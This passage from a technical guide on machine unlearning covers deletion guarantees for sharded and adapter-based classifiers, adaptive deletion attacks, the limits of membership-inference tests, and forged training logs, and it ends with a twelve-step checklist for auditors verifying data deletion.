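A single deletion that doesn't depend on the keys is exact unless the deleted record was the source of a key, because fresh training would otherwise draw the keys from the same distribution. The record was a source with probability $n/N$, so in the earlier notation LegoNet achieves $(\varepsilon, \zeta)$-unlearning with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\zeta = n/N$. On CIFAR-10, a deleted image has a 1 in 500 chance of leaving a noisy copy of its encoding in a model with 100 adapters, and a 1 in 50 chance with 1,000. Over 100 random deletions, the chance of at least one such case is 18% with 100 adapters and 87% with 1,000.

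The noise is unlikely to hide which photo a key came from. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, and someone with the key has to choose between two photos whose encodings are a distance $\Delta$ apart. If they choose the photo whose encoding is nearer the key, they will be wrong with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At $\sigma = \Delta/10$, this probability is less than one in a million.

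More noise would soon make the keys useless. In 512 dimensions, noise adds a random amount to the squared distance between an image and each key, which varies from key to key by about $32\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a typical distance between two images, that variation is 32 times the typical squared distance, so the choice of nearest adapters becomes almost random. The attacker would still pick the right photo 69% of the time at that noise level.

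### Redrawing a key, or avoiding the problem

Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a repair that replaces the deleted source with a remaining record chosen at random. In the earlier example with twelve photos, photo 8 was the source of key D. Suppose the draw picks photo 4 as the replacement, and the noise puts the new key at (2.1, 4.9), on the other side of the plane.

| Adapter | List if key D stays | List if key D moves |
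|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 1, 2, 7 |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 |
| C | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 12 | 2, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| D | 6, 9, 11 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| E | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |

If the key stays, the developer retrains adapters C and D on 10 photos in total. If it moves, five photos change adapters, and the developer retrains A, B, C and D on 18 photos in total.

In a full-size system these repairs are rare. Even if each one required retraining every adapter, the average deletion from CIFAR-10 would retrain 10.2 adapters instead of 10 with $n = 100$ adapters. With 1,000 adapters the average could reach 29.8, because ten times as many keys could be lost and each repair would retrain ten times as many adapters.

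Keys sampled from external data never need redrawing, but the lists may be less even in length. The developer can measure the added work before training by computing $\sum_j |D_j|^2/N$, the expected number of sample visits. The developer shouldn't use the result to choose between external datasets, because that choice would depend on deletable data.

Differential privacy looks less promising for keys made from single images. For $\varepsilon < 1$, the standard Gaussian formula that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite is

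$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\zeta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is here the largest possible distance between two encodings. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 10^{-5}$, every coordinate needs noise with a standard deviation of $5.4\,\Delta_{\max}$, which would destroy the key.

A key that averages 5,000 encodings would need about 5,000 times less noise, because one image changes the average very little. The developer would have to form the groups without using the other private records, for example around external points. The deletions would still be approximate, and the bound weakens as people withdraw more records. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes this as a multiplicative blow-up in $\varepsilon$ when a guarantee for one record is extended to a group. External keys are the better choice unless they make the lists very uneven.

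### Requests that depend on the published model

A sharded system can also lose its deletion guarantee even if it keeps no files derived from a deleted record. The proof for SISA assumes that deletion requests are independent of the random split into shards, but a published model can reveal that split, and later requests may then depend on it.

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which every record appears twice. Suppose there are 300 different records and three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the label of any record in its shard and "don't know" for all others. The majority vote is right only if a record's two copies are in different shards, which is true of about 200 records.

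Suppose someone then deletes both copies of every record that the system gets right. SISA removes them and retrains the affected models. Each of the 100 or so remaining records has both its copies in one shard, so only one model was trained on it and the vote is always wrong. Retraining with a new random split would get about 67 of them right. None of the current models was trained on a deleted record, but SISA keeps the old split, and the deletions have left only the records for which that split works badly.

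Gupta and colleagues also attacked real SISA models trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident of its correct label, then deleted the images they had guessed were in half of the shards. After SISA's deletion, the models for those shards tended to be less accurate than the others. With full retraining, either half is equally likely to be less accurate, so an observer could tell the two procedures apart.

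Their repair is to hide the random choices. The system draws each shard independently and adds noise to the vote, so that every published answer is differentially private with respect to the random seeds. (The training data don't get this protection.) Each answer uses up some of a privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer retrains everything with a new split. If one answer costs $\varepsilon'$ and the total budget is $(\varepsilon, \zeta)$, it lasts for

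$$\left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\,\varepsilon'^2 \ln(1/\zeta)} \right\rfloor$$

answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, that is 22 answers. Gupta and colleagues concede that their constants won't be useful in most realistic settings, though in their experiments much less noise was enough to defeat the attack.

A frozen encoder makes this problem easier to avoid. Gupta and colleagues point out that a method is safe if it is deterministic or uses only randomness drawn after the request. Ridge heads with external keys are deterministic, so they are safe however people choose their deletions. A developer who prefers sampled keys can redraw all of them and retrain every adapter after each batch of requests. With 100 adapters, stored encodings and 30 epochs, retraining takes about as much arithmetic as encoding 42 images.

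Even full retraining can't remove everything that adaptive deletion requests reveal. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) gives an example in which a model publishes the sum of its records, which are either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number requests deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The first set sums to −1, so only the 2 remains and the retrained model publishes 2. The second sums to 1, so the retrained model publishes −2. Anyone who knows this rule can tell from the new sum whether the deleted middle record was −1 or 1. Because which records remain depends on the deleted one, protecting it requires privacy for the remaining records too.

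Chourasia and Shah also warn that partial computations kept between deletions can leak deleted data through later releases. Ridge sums avoid this problem because, after the subtraction, they match the sums of the remaining records. The leads stored by the shortcut for rechecking labels are still a risk, since they can depend on the history of requests even when the published head is exact. An auditor should therefore compare both the model and the saved state with those from a fresh run.

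### What tests on the outputs can show

Accuracy on deleted records doesn't show whether a deletion is complete. LegoNet's accuracy on them stayed at 94% after an exact deletion. A developer can also get zero accuracy on a deleted class just by removing its output from the head, leaving all the other weights as they were.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any model, they construct another with exactly the same outputs whose hidden layer also contains all the old features, connected to the output by zero weights. Any score computed from outputs is therefore the same for both models. They also tried to remove a hidden trigger from an image classifier by editing its last layer. The edit cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images raised it to at least 76%.

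Linear heads are an exception. An auditor who knows the encoder can compute a ridge head's weights from its raw scores on $d$ inputs with linearly independent encodings, then compare them with the weights from a refit. LegoNet outputs only the average of its adapters' scores, so the auditor would need each adapter's scores separately.

The most common test is membership inference, which predicts from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. Testers usually report an AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and many researchers treat a value near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting.

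How reliably an attack can check a deletion depends partly on how good the attack is. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that attacks tailored to each record are much stronger than attacks that use a single rule for all records, and that the weaker attacks make approximate unlearning look safer than it is. Two leading unlearning methods made more than half of the records that stayed in the training set more exposed.

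The comparison group matters just as much. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned small language models with low-rank adapters and then retrained them without the deleted texts, so the correct AUC was 0.5. Across four combinations of dataset and model, the test gave AUCs from 0.122 to 0.474, including 0.257 for Qwen on a set of book excerpts. The "non-members" in that case were texts that had probably been absent from pretraining, so fine-tuning was not the only difference between them and the deleted texts. When the comparison used unused texts from the same pool as the deleted ones, the AUC rose to 0.523.

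Gulati and Wunder therefore recommend checking the test on a few exactly retrained models before using it to judge anything else. They require the model to stay useful as well, because damaging it can also bring the AUC close to 0.5.

A developer with small heads can go further and find out whether a test could detect a failed deletion at all. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) trains several models with the data and several without, then computes

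$$d' = \frac{\bar L_{\text{without}} - \bar L_{\text{with}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}},$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean loss on the deleted data. If $d'$ is close to zero, the two groups overlap and passing the test means little. That is quite likely for one photo among 5,000. A clear failure, on the other hand, is good evidence that something is wrong.

### Comparing the model before and after

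An exact deletion can make the deleted record easier to identify, because someone who kept the old model's answers can compare them with the new model's to see what changed. Someone who sees only the new model learns no more about the record than they would from a model retrained without it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the attack on 256 small, deliberately overfitted ridge heads. With the new head alone, the attack did no better than guessing. With both the old and new heads, its AUC was 0.9998 for a single deletion and 0.953 for a batch of 250, so batching helped only a little. Publishing labels without scores brought the attack close to chance on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

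In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026), Fu, Naderloui and colleagues sort records into deleted, retained and never seen by comparing a model's probabilities before and after the deletion. They were right 95.6% of the time on SISA models trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) balanced privacy and accuracy better than the other two defences they tried, differential privacy and publishing only labels.

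LegoNet probably also leaks information about the deleted record because a deletion leaves most of the model unchanged. In the twelve-photo example, deleting photo 8 without moving its key changes predictions only for inputs that activate C or D. Anyone who compares enough predictions from before and after the deletion can find the region where they changed, and the deleted record's encoding is probably in or near that region.

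An auditor may need both versions, but the public doesn't. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) similarly separates what an internal auditor can inspect from what the published model reveals.

### Auditing the procedure

A training log might seem to prove a deletion even if outputs can't. The operator saves each checkpoint with the batch of data that produced the next one, and the auditor repeats the training steps to see whether the results match the saved checkpoints.

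Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how an operator could fake such a log. A training step follows the average gradient of a batch, and a different batch can have almost the same average. The operator looks for a batch without the deleted record that gives nearly the same step, and logs it in place of the real one. The model doesn't change. For a small network trained on handwritten digits in batches of 1,000, trying random batches gave steps that differed from the originals by about $10^{-6}$. An auditor has to allow for some error because different hardware gives slightly different results.

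*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that a random data point is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data. This offers limited reassurance when the operator is under suspicion, since the operator could have engineered it. Bit-for-bit replay, as in Abdullah X's system, should make forgery much harder because the replayed result must match exactly.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the log can prove unlearning. An operator can only claim to have used a particular algorithm, and an outsider must be able to check that claim. *zkUnlearner* (2025) works towards such checks with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging batches.

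With a frozen encoder and stored encodings, the auditor can often check a deletion by repeating the training. It is harder to check that the operator has supplied the real data. An operator could replace a deleted photo with a slightly cropped copy, and a correctly retrained model would still learn from the photo. The auditor therefore needs a training data list that the operator fixed before the deletion request arrived.

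### A checklist for an auditor

1. Write down what the operator promises: exact or approximate deletion, for which model version, and whether it covers pretraining.
2. Obtain a timestamped fingerprint of the full data list from before the request. The list should use random identifiers, because a plain hash of a photo lets anyone who has the photo confirm that it was there.
3. Check that the new list is the old one minus the deleted records. Ask for the origin of anything added since, and search for near-copies.
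4. Go through the table of possible traces, and ask for the code and input data behind each file. Treat any file of unknown origin as dependent on the record.
5. Compare the encoder with its published version, including the running averages, and encode a sample of inputs again.
6. Ask how the operator chose the keys, groups and settings. If deletable data played a part, repeat the choice without the record.
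7. Retrain the affected adapters from fresh random weights, with seeds chosen by the auditor. Refit a sample of the others too, in case the operator's list of affected adapters is wrong.
8. For ridge heads, compare the weights and stored sums with the refit in 64-bit arithmetic. For randomly trained heads, compare several runs, or replay the original seeds exactly.
9. Find out whether requesters could see the model between deletions. If they could, ask for a deterministic method or for a full retraining with new random choices.
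10. Run membership tests only after checking them on retrained models, and investigate any clear failure.
11. Confirm that the operator has withdrawn the old model from every server and deleted the back-ups that contain the record.
12. Keep the request date, random identifier, affected adapters, code version, seeds and file fingerprints, but no copy of the record or its encoding.
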